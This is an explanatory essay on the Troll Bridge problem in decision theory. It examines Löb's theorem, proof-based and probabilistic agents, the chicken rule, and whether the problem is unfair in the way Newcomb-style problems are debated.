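# Is Troll Bridge an unfair decision problem?

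## What is Troll Bridge, and why does the agent refuse to cross?

Troll Bridge is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose between actions. It concerns an agent that can reason mathematically about its own source code and wants to cross a bridge. A troll who lives under the bridge will blow it up with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up.

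Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the problem in a 2019 post, *Troll Bridge*, and credited its results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent that weighs its actions by what it can prove about them will prove that the troll blows up the bridge if it crosses, so it refuses to cross. Yet in the basic version, the troll blows up the bridge only if ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction, which hardly anyone believes. Some defenders of such agents reply that the problem is unfair, and that refusing to cross doesn't count against any decision theory.

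### The payoffs and the logic behind them

"Dumb" needs an exact meaning before anyone can prove anything about it. In the basic version it means inconsistent. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers that is strong enough to express statements about computer programs and about proofs. Write □P for "PA proves P" and ⊥ for a contradiction, so that □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. The agent's utility U is then:

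- −10 if the agent crosses and □⊥;
- +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent;
- 0 if the agent stays off the bridge.

An inconsistent system proves every statement. An agent using an inconsistent PA would therefore prove that crossing is good and cross because of that proof, which is the "dumb reason" the troll is looking for.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem already spells some trouble here. If PA is consistent, PA cannot prove that it is, so the agent cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But this explains only a lack of confidence. The agent in Troll Bridge goes further and proves that crossing ends in the explosion, and for that it needs Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties that face agents who are part of the world they reason about, give it in symbols:

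□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. So PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P, even though □P → P only expresses trust in PA's own proofs. Replacing P with ⊥ gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because □⊥ → ⊥ is the statement that PA is consistent.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action, and causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by what it would cause. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) points out that the two agree in most situations and disagree in rare ones. In a 2021 post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski uses "CDT" more loosely for any theory with a separate notion of what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, whether or not that notion involves physical causes.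 An agent using proof-based decision theory, also called MUDT, takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility. Demski counts this theory as a relative of EDT. Both add the action to what the agent already knows and look at what follows, EDT by updating probabilities and proof-based decision theory by adding an axiom.

Proof-based agents have an old weakness. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so an agent that can prove it will not do something can also prove any consequence of doing it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 pays better. Let P be the statement "taking the $5 yields 5, and taking the $10 yields 0". If P is provable, the agent, given enough time to search, finds the proof and takes the $5. Since it does not take the $10, "if it takes the $10,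 it gets 0" is true, and P holds. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

The chicken rule is meant to block such spurious proofs, in which an agent rejects an action because it can prove that it will not take it. If the agent proves that it will not take an action, the rule makes it take that action immediately, so no such proof exists if PA is sound. Vladimir Nesov came up with the idea, and Slepnev (2011) made it the first step of a proof-based agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calling it "playing chicken with the universe".

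An agent can get the same protection without an explicit clause by searching for proofs of the highest utility first. Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains why in *UDT with Known Search Order*. If PA proved that the agent will not take some action, PA would also prove, vacuously, that the action yields the maximum utility. The agent would find that proof first and take the action. Benson-Tilsen also shows that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, this is the only order that guarantees the best result.

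### The proof, line by line

The agent in *Troll Bridge* relies on search order in this way. Its code, as one reader of the post transcribed it, amounts to this:

```
if PA proves "cross → U = 10":       cross
else if PA proves "stay → U = 10":   stay
else if PA proves "cross → U = 0":   cross
else if PA proves "stay → U = 0":    stay
else:                                stay
```

The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields +10 or that crossing yields 0. (To run this code in full the agent needs an oracle that can tell it whether PA proves a given sentence. It is an idealisation, and the same goes for Slepnev's and Benson-Tilsen's agents.)

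All of the following takes place inside PA.

1. Suppose □(cross → U = −10): PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Given the code, PA must have proved either cross → U = 10 or cross → U = 0.
4. U has only one value. PA has now proved two different values for it on the condition that the agent crosses, so PA proves that the agent does not cross: □¬cross.
5. From "the agent does not cross" it follows vacuously that if it crosses, U = 10. So □(cross → U = 10).
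6. Whenever PA proves something, PA also proves that it has proved it. So PA proves that there is a proof of cross → U = 10. The first line of the code makes the agent cross whenever there is such a proof, and PA can read the code. So □cross.
7. PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it does not. So □⊥.
8. The agent has crossed and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
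9. Drop the supposition that the agent crosses. What remains is: cross → U = −10.
10. Drop the supposition of provability too. What remains is: □(cross → U = −10) → (cross → U = −10).
11. PA has proved this last statement outright, so Löb's theorem applies to it, and PA proves cross → U = −10.

The post compresses steps 4 to 7 into a remark that PA is inconsistent "by way of 0=-10 or +10=-10", which leaves out part of the argument. Two different values for crossing contradict each other only if the agent crosses, so on their own they prove only that it stays. A reader got stuck at this point and then worked out the missing steps. A proof that the agent stays leads to a contradiction because the agent does whatever PA proves it will not do. This rule, which is meant to protect against spurious proofs, is therefore part of the proof that crossing is fatal.

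PA proves that crossing yields −10 and that staying yields 0. If PA also proved that crossing yields +10 or 0, steps 4 to 7 would make it inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, neither of the lines that lead to crossing takes effect, and the agent stays.

A commenter found a more serious gap in the post's version. There the agent first supposes that it crosses, then supposes the proof, and applies Löb's theorem while the supposition of crossing is still open. This amounts to inferring A → B from A → (□B → B), which is not valid in general. For example, if A is the statement □B → B, then A → (□B → B) is trivially true, and the inference would give (□B → B) → B for every B. When B is ⊥, that formula is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency. The argument works if the agent instead supposes the proof first and the crossing second, as in the steps above, closes both suppositions,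 and only then applies Löb's theorem to the whole conditional "cross → U = −10". Demski uses this order elsewhere in the same discussion and reaches the same conclusion.

### Is the problem a disguised paradox?

Another reader doubted that the problem is well posed, and compared it to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. If PA is inconsistent, this reader argued, mathematics breaks down and nothing the agent proves matters. If PA is consistent, an agent that has crossed cannot have proved that crossing yields −10. The reader concluded that the proof supposes something absurd, and that anything derived from that supposition is worthless.

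Demski answered that standard logic allows any supposition, because supposing something doesn't require believing it. For example, to prove that A implies not-not-A, one supposes A, then supposes not-A, and derives a contradiction. The second supposition is allowed even though it contradicts the first. Absurd suppositions are normally harmless because their consequences remain conditional on them. Here, Löb's theorem allows a conclusion that no longer depends on the supposition, so a reader who finds the result incredible should focus on that theorem.

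The reader also offered a parody that replaces "U = −10" with "1 = 2" to argue that crossing implies 1 = 2. The parody fails because its suppositions yield only □(1 = 2), the claim that PA *proves* 1 = 2. Löb's theorem requires deriving 1 = 2 itself, which does not follow in PA from □(1 = 2). In Troll Bridge, the payoff rule supplies the missing step from provability to utility, because an agent that crosses while □⊥ holds gets −10 by definition.

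If PA is consistent, the agent stays and U is 0. This involves no contradiction, unlike Russell's paradox, where either answer leads to one. The lines of the proof in which the agent crosses and the bridge explodes are then false, but they hold only under the proof's two suppositions. The conclusions that don't depend on either supposition are true, including the statement that crossing implies U = −10, which is true because the agent does not cross. An objection to the agent therefore has to be about how it uses such a statement to decide what to do, and whether that is a mistake is a separate dispute.

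### An agent that can take risks

A proof-based agent has a reasonable justification for not crossing, because it acts only on what it can prove and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. *Troll Bridge* accepts this, but says it is strange that the agent is certain crossing would lead to an explosion. An agent that uses probabilities lacks this justification, since it could consider an explosion unlikely and take the chance.

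In Demski's second version, the agent's probabilities respect logic, meaning that it gives probability one to whatever has a proof and zero to whatever has a refutation. If P(cross) = 0, it crosses. If P(stay) = 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The agent evaluates an action by conditioning on taking it, which would mean dividing zero by zero if the action had probability zero. The first two rules, a chicken rule for probabilities, prevent this. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the P(cross) = 0 rule.

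Suppose the agent's logic proves cross → U = −10, and suppose the agent crosses. It crosses only if crossing has the higher expected utility or if P(cross) = 0. The agent is certain of whatever its logic proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, which rules out the first reason. It must therefore have crossed because P(cross) = 0. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses for that reason, so U = −10. This shows that if the agent's logic proves cross → U = −10, then crossing does yield −10. The agent's logic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves cross → U = −10. The agent therefore gives crossing an expected utility of −10 and stays.

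The agent would refuse to cross however small the loss from the explosion was. Suppose the loss were 0.000001 instead of 10. An agent that gave the explosion probability p would value crossing at 10(1 − p) − 0.000001p, which is above zero unless p exceeds roughly 0.9999999. Almost any doubt about the explosion should therefore make it cross. The agent stays because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so p is 1 and it expects to lose 0.000001 by crossing and nothing by staying.

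The agent can be certain that crossing would lead to an explosion even if it thinks the troll's clause is very unlikely to fire, because its decision depends on the probability of an explosion *given that it crosses*. In the agent's beliefs, it stays in every case where the clause does not fire. It gives crossing a small probability, and all the cases in which it crosses end in an explosion. More confidence in its own logic makes crossing less probable, but an explosion is still certain if it crosses. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski names this as the test of a real Troll Bridge. An agent that refused because it thought PA was probably inconsistent would look quite reasonable, but this one refuses whatever its starting beliefs.

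Real agents do not know every consequence of their axioms. One commenter suspected that this would break the proof, since an agent with a limited search may never find the proof that crossing is bad. Demski replied that the agent only needs to respect the proofs it can find and eventually find the Löbian one, though there is no general guarantee that a limited search will find it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), following work by Critch, states a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Roughly, if a statement φ(k) depends on a length limit k, and the system proves that, for all large enough k, φ(k) is true if it has a proof no longer than k, then such a proof exists for all large enough k. So limiting the search does not by itself avoid the problem, though the details have to be checked for each agent.

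### Where the example came from

Eisenstat's original problem, which had no bridge or troll, was a counterexample to a proposed definition of logical counterfactuals. These are claims about what would follow if an agent gave a different output from the one its code determines. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that the lengths of proofs determine which of these claims are true. Under his conjecture, if PA proves φ → ψ, and either does not prove φ → not-ψ or needs a far longer proof to do so, then ψ would have been true if φ had been.

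In Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof in PA that doing so yields 10. The argument extends PA with the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0. In this extended theory, PA must be consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0. The agent must also have found its proof, so PA proves both that action 1 yields 10 and that the agent takes it. PA therefore already proves the added assumption, so adding it to PA, which is consistent, keeps the theory consistent. This means the extended theory proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

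PA does not prove the opposite, because it cannot prove its own consistency, and if PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 and receive 0. Garrabrant's definition therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat thought both claims were intuitively wrong, and was surprised that any notion of counterfactual would make them *certain*.

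Using proof length does not fix the definition either. If the agent searches only proofs up to length n, the length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, because it can simulate the agent and show that it takes action 2, which makes any claim about action 1 vacuously true. But that proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1, so the shorter proof gives the wrong answer. Eisenstat blamed the step that reasons from the action back to the proof search that caused it. The step is logically valid, but it runs from effect to cause, while a question about what would happen if the agent took action 1 is about effects.

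## What would make the problem unfair, and does the troll's rule qualify?

The complaint that a decision problem rewards the wrong kind of agent long predates Troll Bridge and goes back to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent can take one opaque box, or that box together with a second one that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always get $1,000,000. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer affect the contents and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

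### Rewards for irrationality

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was reserved for the irrational and was already absent when they chose. He took this moral from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. On this view, ending up poorer is not evidence that two-boxers chose wrongly.

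Lewis did not expect one-boxers to accept this, and he gave an argument for why they need not. Suppose the predictor announces a new policy of leaving the million for whoever makes the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. If that choice is taking one box, then one-boxers can expect the million and two-boxers can't, so EDT counts taking one box as rational after all. If it is taking both boxes, then two-boxers can expect the million, so EDT counts taking both as rational. And if EDT is indifferent, the predictor never leaves the million, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 and EDT is not indifferent. Every case ends in contradiction, so the announced policy is impossible. An evidential agent can therefore do worse than agents it considers irrational only if it doesn't expect to, while a causal agent in Newcomb's problem expects to do worse. Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

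The agent in Troll Bridge reasons much like an evidential agent and misses out on the +10. This doesn't conflict with Lewis's argument, because the agent doesn't expect the +10. It is certain that crossing would make the bridge explode. It could also make the two-boxer's excuse that the +10 was never available to an agent of its kind. But the two-boxer's opaque box really is empty, whereas the bridge in the basic version is sound as long as PA is consistent.

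### Definitions of a fair problem

Some problems are useless for judging how an agent reasons. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans your brain and tortures you if you are more than minimally rational. You would be better off irrational, but nobody would conclude that irrationality is a good method for making decisions. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends a rival to both EDT and CDT, grants that a mind reader could likewise pay $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT. Any theory can face a problem like this, so doing badly on one is not evidence against the theory.

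The same work informally calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor doesn't care how or why an agent comes to take one box.

A stricter version of the second condition applies to the mechanism that computes the payoff. A problem is *decision-determined* if no step of this mechanism refers to any property of the agent except the choices it makes, or would make, in the problem. It is *action-determined* if the mechanism refers only to actions the agent has already taken. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, since the predictor responds to a choice the agent has not yet made. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept action-determined problems as fair and still object that Newcomb's problem is unfair.

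There is also a version in the logic of provability. Let a and b stand for the actions of two agents, and P for the outcome that the problem assigns to an action. The problem counts as fair if the logic proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

In words, two agents that do the same thing get the same outcome.

Some problems satisfy this formula but still look rigged. For any proof-based theory, one can construct a problem that computes what the theory would do in it, then gives the second-best outcome to every agent that does the same and the best outcome to every agent that does something else. The outcome depends only on the action, yet the theory can never get the best outcome, while a simple rival does. *Functional Decision Theory* discusses a similar game, in which agents win by acting differently from a copy of a particular agent, and calls it intuitively unfair to that agent. A fair comparison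 would give the rival its own version of the game, with a copy of the rival. But the paper offers no general, principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

For every problem that provably satisfies the formula, adding some finite set of true axioms to PA lets a proof-based agent get the best available outcome. An agent that loses a fair problem of this kind may therefore have a sound method but too few axioms.

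### Three trolls

Whether the problem is fair depends on which definition is used and which troll the agent faces. In the table, PA is consistent, and "simply crosses" means that the agent crosses the bridge for the first time, without calculating anything.

| Troll | When it blows up a crossing agent | Agent that simply crosses | Agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency troll | PA is inconsistent | +10 | 0 |
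| Clause troll | The agent crossed because of its P(cross) = 0 rule | +10 | 0 |
| Record troll | The agent was exploring, or had no record of safe crossings | −10 | 0 |

In the basic version of the problem, what the consistency troll does depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a fact of arithmetic. Any two agents that cross therefore get the same payoff, whatever their logic or reasons. This means the problem satisfies the formula above. It is even action-determined, since the troll waits until the agent has crossed and makes no predictions. This troll is fairer than Newcomb's predictor by the standard that suits causal decision theorists best.

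The requirement of accurate beliefs is harder to apply. The agent knows the payoff rule and its own code, and its conclusion "if the agent crosses, U = −10" is true as a material conditional, if only because the agent doesn't cross. Someone who reads the sentence as a claim about what would happen if the agent crossed will probably call it false. On that reading, the agent has an inaccurate belief and the problem is not fair. But that would be an odd way to excuse the theory, because nobody misled the agent, which reached the belief by following the theory.

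This agent lacks the axiom that PA is consistent. If we add it, the agent can prove at once that crossing yields +10, and it crosses. The troll could respond by checking whether the enlarged system is consistent, and then the Löbian proof works for that system as it did for PA.

The clause troll, which guards the bridge in the version with probabilities, does examine how the agent decides. Suppose one agent crosses because it expects +10, and another crosses because a rule makes it do so when it assigns crossing probability zero. The troll blows up only the second, although both took the same action. This fails every version of the second condition, and the case for calling the problem unfair is strongest here.

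Still, the problem may not need this feature. Suppose the agent gives probability zero only to what its logic refutes. If P(cross) = 0, the logic has refuted crossing. But the logic can also prove that the agent crosses whenever P(cross) = 0, so it proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. The troll's rule can therefore apply to this agent only if the agent's logic is inconsistent. If the troll checked only for that inconsistency, the agent would still refuse to cross, and the rule would give all crossing agents the same payoff.

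Neither the consistency troll nor the clause troll ever blows up an agent that refuses to cross. That agent only misses out on the +10 it could have had by crossing. The demon with the brain scanner, by contrast, tortures rational people whatever they do.

No agent can win with the record troll, because an agent needs a record to cross safely and a safe crossing to build a record. Every crossing therefore ends at −10. The rule refers to the agent's history and motives, but in practice it treats all crossing agents the same. Refusing is the right choice, and the problem doesn't count against any theory.

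### Does Demski keep moving the target?

In a comment on *Troll Bridge*, Stuart Armstrong objected that the argument depends too much on the details of the agent's code. He argued that the proof would fail if the last line were "else: cross" instead of "else: stay".

Demski replied that he thought it would be worrying enough if an agent were sensible only with the right default action, since nobody has explained how to choose it in advance. He also proposed a new troll, which blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent *or* if the agent reaches its "else" line. The agent should then conclude again that crossing is fatal, though Demski had not checked this variant in detail. For a probabilistic agent that breaks ties by crossing, he extended the troll's rule to cover ties. He acknowledged that these changes weaken one of his criticisms. He could no longer complain that the agent reasons as though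 it controlled the consistency of PA, only that a circular argument leads it to reject an action as a sign of its own insanity.

Demski may have conceded more than he had to. Armstrong then suggested a more general agent that considers every possible utility, including −10, and Demski showed that the original proof still applies to it. PA can prove that staying yields 0, so the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields at least as much. Armstrong agreed. The same reasoning seems to deal with the changed last line. In the code set out earlier, the agent stays when it finds the proof that staying yields 0, unless it has already acted, so it never reaches the last line. PA can prove this too. The rule for ties also doesn't matter to a probabilistic agent that is certain crossing yields −10 and staying yields 0.

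Random exploration requires a real change to the troll. A learning agent could cross now and then, whatever it believes, to discover that the bridge is safe. Demski replied that an agent that crosses at random is also crossing for a dumb reason, because it isn't crossing on the grounds that crossing is a good idea. He also sees exploration as closely related to the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action to which it gives probability zero. The rule could be extended to any action whose probability is below some small number ε, and a small further change would have the agent take the action at random with probability ε.

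The troll for an exploring agent therefore blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 in some round, but crosses anyway. Then it must have been exploring or have assigned crossing probability zero, and the bridge explodes in both cases. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing yields −10.

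This agent does sometimes get blown up. If it explores with probability ε and then flips a coin to decide whether to cross, it crosses in about ε/2 of the rounds and loses an average of 5ε per round. Every crossing it makes ends in an explosion, which confirms its belief. Demski adds, without giving the proof, that a more sophisticated exploring agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. That agent uses logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them.

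Demski changes the troll when a designer changes the agent, so it is understandable to object that the problem keeps changing. Since one can build a losing problem for any proof-based theory, defeating each new agent with a new troll isn't much of an achievement by itself. Demski replies that the rule stays the same in words and only its translation into code depends on the agent. That defence works only if "dumb reason" has a definite meaning before anyone picks the agent to be tested.

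### What counts as a bad reason?

In *All of Chantiel's Comments + Replies*, a reader named Chantiel doubted that the troll's rule qualifies. Chantiel could not find a definition of a "bad" reason under which evidential agents must fail while other agents get across the bridge.

If a bad reason is an irrational one, or the chicken rule, then an evidential agent that controls what it thinks about can avoid trouble. It can tell itself that it is generally reasonable and will probably be fine, and stop thinking before it reaches the Löbian proof.

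Suppose instead that a reason is bad if the agent expects a good outcome from crossing when its logic proves that the outcome will be bad. Then no sensible agent can cross, whatever its theory of counterfactuals. Take any agent that crosses either because of a chicken rule or because its counterfactuals favour crossing. Suppose its logic proves that crossing yields −10, and it crosses anyway. If it crossed because of the chicken rule, its reason was bad. If it crossed because its counterfactuals gave crossing a value above −10, its reason was also bad, because its logic contradicts them. The troll blows up the bridge either way, and Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10. An agent could escape only by expecting less than −10 from staying on the bank, which would not be sensible.

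Demski argued that an agent that stops thinking at a convenient moment isn't following EDT unless someone supplies a rule for when to stop. The Löbian proof is also short, so the agent may already have found it by then. He argued that the other definition begs the question, because the dispute is about whether counterfactuals may depart from what the logic proves, and a troll that punishes crossing despite a proof against it punishes every theory whose counterfactuals do. Demski found it surprising that this troll also defeats agents whose counterfactuals follow the logic.

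He also rejected the demand for a single definition of "bad". He thought one starts with a particular decision theory and tailors the definition to it. For someone who thinks agents should evaluate actions by proofs, an inconsistent logic is a convincing example of bad reasoning. He suggested a general standard that proponents of the theory should agree that the reason looks bad. He later added that the agent itself should find it bad in a broad range of situations. For instance, a proof-based agent would expect a future self with an inconsistent logic to make poor decisions in nearly every situation.

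This is a reasonable standard for criticising one theory at a time, and it prevents the critic from choosing whatever trigger works. It also gives the theory's defenders something close to a veto. Demski reports that some proponents of proof-based decision theory use this veto. They say the agent can sensibly regard itself as controlling PA's consistency, so its reasoning isn't bad and the problem is unfair. He considers this the crux of the argument.

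Tailoring a troll to each theory also means that the payoffs can't rank the theories unless the trolls are equally hard on them. *Functional Decision Theory* left this problem open in its game about copies, and Demski's standard does not solve it.

### Demski's two tests

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski asks what distinguishes a real Troll Bridge from a problem that merely torments the agent. His first test, mentioned earlier, is that the agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs. His second is whether an agent that always fails still seems to have an easy way out that it doesn't take.

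Demski's example of a problem that fails is a troll that punishes only exploration, facing a reinforcement learning agent. The agent learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning. If it starts out believing that crossing is bad, it crosses only when exploring, so it gets blown up every time and keeps that belief. An agent that starts out believing the opposite keeps crossing safely. The outcome depends on the agent's starting beliefs, and he says this "just seems like an unfair problem". If the troll also punishes agents that have no record of safe crossings, failure is certain. This version, the record troll in the table, passes the first test but fails the second, because it leaves the agent no way out. In *Troll Bridge*, he compares refusing to cross in this case to keeping your hand out of a fire that burns you every time.

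The first test also separates Troll Bridge from a similar-looking problem in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If an evidential agent believes that she almost always takes the $1, she treats taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her. She expects that choice to lose her $900, so she takes the $1. If she had started out believing that she almost always takes the $100, the same reasoning would have led her to take it. Better starting beliefs would therefore correct her choice, but they would not correct the choice of the agent in Troll Bridge.

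The second test is less secure. Demski relies on a strong intuition that the agent "could just cross, and all would be well", but a defender of the agent denies that all would be well if it crossed. The payoffs in the table are slightly more neutral evidence. With the consistency troll and the clause troll, another agent can cross the same bridge and collect +10, while with the record troll no agent can. The first two versions therefore have a winning action, but whether it was available to *this* agent remains disputed.

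### A contest or a counterexample

*Troll Bridge* presents the problem as a counterexample to both decision theories and notions of counterfactual, and these two uses need different support.

Using Troll Bridge to criticize a decision theory means comparing the agent's payoff with what it could have got under another theory. The problem has to be fair, because a low payoff isn't evidence against a theory if the troll rewards agents for how they think. Demski makes this criticism of the probabilistic agent, which gives up +10 even when the explosion would do it almost no harm, but not of the proof-based agent, whose refusal to cross he finds understandable. That criticism uses the clause troll, whose rule is the less fair of the two, so it is stronger if the consistency troll can take the clause troll's place.

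A counterexample to a theory of counterfactuals concerns what the agent believes, in this case that the bridge would certainly explode if it crossed. Whether that belief is correct does not depend on which agents the problem rewards. *Functional Decision Theory* itself criticises causal reasoning with a story in which nearly everyone loses. Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting in whichever city the agent chooses. A causal agent imagines changing cities while Death stays put, so it thinks it has at least an even chance of survival. It therefore refuses to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give it an even chance, although it values survival at $1,000,000. Even if Death treats travellers unfairly, the agent has misjudged its options. Similarly, an unfair troll would not make the agent's belief about the bridge correct. To show that the belief is wrong, a critic needs an independent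 reason to think the bridge would have held.

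## Is the agent's reasoning a mistake, or correct for that agent?

Demski told Chantiel that his verdict on proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether the agent can reasonably think its action controls PA's consistency. The defenders who call the problem unfair say it can, in which case the troll punishes good reasoning.

"Control" is a loose word here. Gurkenglas, a commenter who took the agent's side, asked about someone who jumps off a roof only if he can (falsely) prove it wise. Does he choose whether he is insane by choosing whether to jump? Demski replied that he was describing how the agent behaves. It chooses by working out what each action implies, so it acts *as if* it controlled those implications. Causal decision theorists similarly complain that evidential agents treat correlation as causation, and evidential agents don't accept that description of themselves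 either.

### The case for the agent

Gurkenglas restated the agent's reasoning in a way that sounds sane. Suppose I cross. Then I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that I am consistent. So I am inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. I had therefore better not cross.

This reaches the conclusion by a different route from Demski's proof, because it never supposes that PA has proved crossing to be bad. If the agent crosses, PA has proved that crossing yields +10. Crossing yields +10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved that it is consistent if the agent crosses. PA can also prove that the agent does cross, since it can read the code and check the proof that set the agent off. PA has therefore proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. (The agent would also cross on a proof that crossing yields 0. But crossing never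 yields 0, so PA would then have refuted crossing, and it would vacuously prove that crossing yields +10 as well.)

One commenter pointed out that an outside observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. A defender of the agent's reasoning can argue that the agent also knows its code, so it should conclude the same about itself.

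Another commenter compared the agent to one that acts only when it is sure that its logic is consistent. That agent would never act, but it wouldn't be making a mistake, because it isn't at fault for lacking a certainty that logic cannot give. The same commenter imagined how the agent might defend its belief that PA's consistency depends on what it does. If you saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so PA's consistency depends on the ball as much as on the agent. Demski thought this confused the consistency of the world with the consistency of PA. An agent that uses PA can prove that the ball won't both stop and keep rolling, but it can't prove that PA is consistent, so it is sure of the first and unsure only of the second.

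Another defence of the agent's reasoning uses models, the mathematical structures in which a theory's axioms are true. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent stays, because the agent would then cross. So PA plus the statement "the agent crosses" is consistent and has models. In all of these models, the statement "PA proves a contradiction" is true, though the number that encodes the proof is larger than every ordinary number, and so the bridge explodes. A commenter argued that supposing the agent crosses just means moving to these models, as supposing the axiom of choice means moving from the set theory ZF to ZFC.

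The comparison with the axiom of choice is not quite right. ZF leaves that axiom open, but in ordinary arithmetic the agent definitely does not cross. Any scenario in which it crosses must therefore change something. The defender keeps the agent's code fixed and changes the arithmetic, while a critic would keep the arithmetic fixed and let the agent depart from its code, in which case the bridge holds.

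### Predicting the agent and being the agent

The commenter who introduced the outside observer was criticising the agent. The commenter argued that the observer's inference is correct for the observer but wrong for an agent that is still deciding. On this view, the agent should consider what crossing would cause and ignore whatever else crossing logically implies. Whether the logic is consistent determines what the agent does, not the reverse. Demski replied that this was exactly the problem he was pointing at.

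He told the commenter with the rolling ball that he had no direct objection to the idea that an agent could control PA's consistency by doing what PA says it won't do. His objections were that it seemed absurd to be certain that the bridge would collapse, particularly when the agent thinks so just because it thinks so, and that thinking this way seemed to lead to poor outcomes.

The complaint about outcomes won't persuade anyone who already considers the problem unfair, so the case against the agent's reasoning depends mostly on the complaint about circularity. But circularity is not always a fault. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, up to k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates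 if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, and Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question all got it wrong at first. The two programs cooperate if k is large enough. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, and by a version of Löb's theorem, this implies that such a proof exists.

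A commenter on Demski's post made the same point with a friendlier bridge, which is safe if and only if there is a proof of its safety. An agent could reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe, so it should cross. This reasoning is circular but seems fine. However, a reply noted that the agent can prove this bridge safe without mentioning its own actions. A proof of safety implies safety by definition, so Löb's theorem gives the result directly.

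The two FairBots also differ from the agent at the troll's bridge in that their circular proof is about something they then do, so anyone can run the programs and see that it is true. The agent proves something about crossing the bridge but then doesn't cross, so running it never tests the proof's conclusion.

### A queen sacrifice

Demski used a chess example to try to show what is wrong with the agent's reasoning. Suppose a player believes that only poor players move their queen into danger, but in the current position doing so forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that exposing the queen would mean they are a poor player, who would probably bungle the mate, so they shouldn't do it. Demski's rule is to work out the consequences of a move without presuming insanity. Otherwise a player could avoid a move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player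 avoids it.

Gurkenglas was not convinced, arguing that a player whose skill varies from day to day, and who has just made several bad moves, should trust today's calculations less. The player can foresee this and avoid positions that look good to weak players but are bad for them. In one of Gurkenglas's examples, three subroutines with unknown voting weights choose the moves. The first plays good chess, the second favors moving big pieces, and the third tries to win given the other two. Moves A and B both lead to a gambit that wins 80% of the time if the first subroutine has sole control, but the second would ruin it. Move C wins 75% of the time. The second subroutine gives B a little support and A none, so if B wins the vote, the second subroutine probably has a lot of weight and will ruin the gambit. The third subroutine should therefore vote for A and against B, and it would be right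 to judge a move partly by what choosing it reveals about the player.

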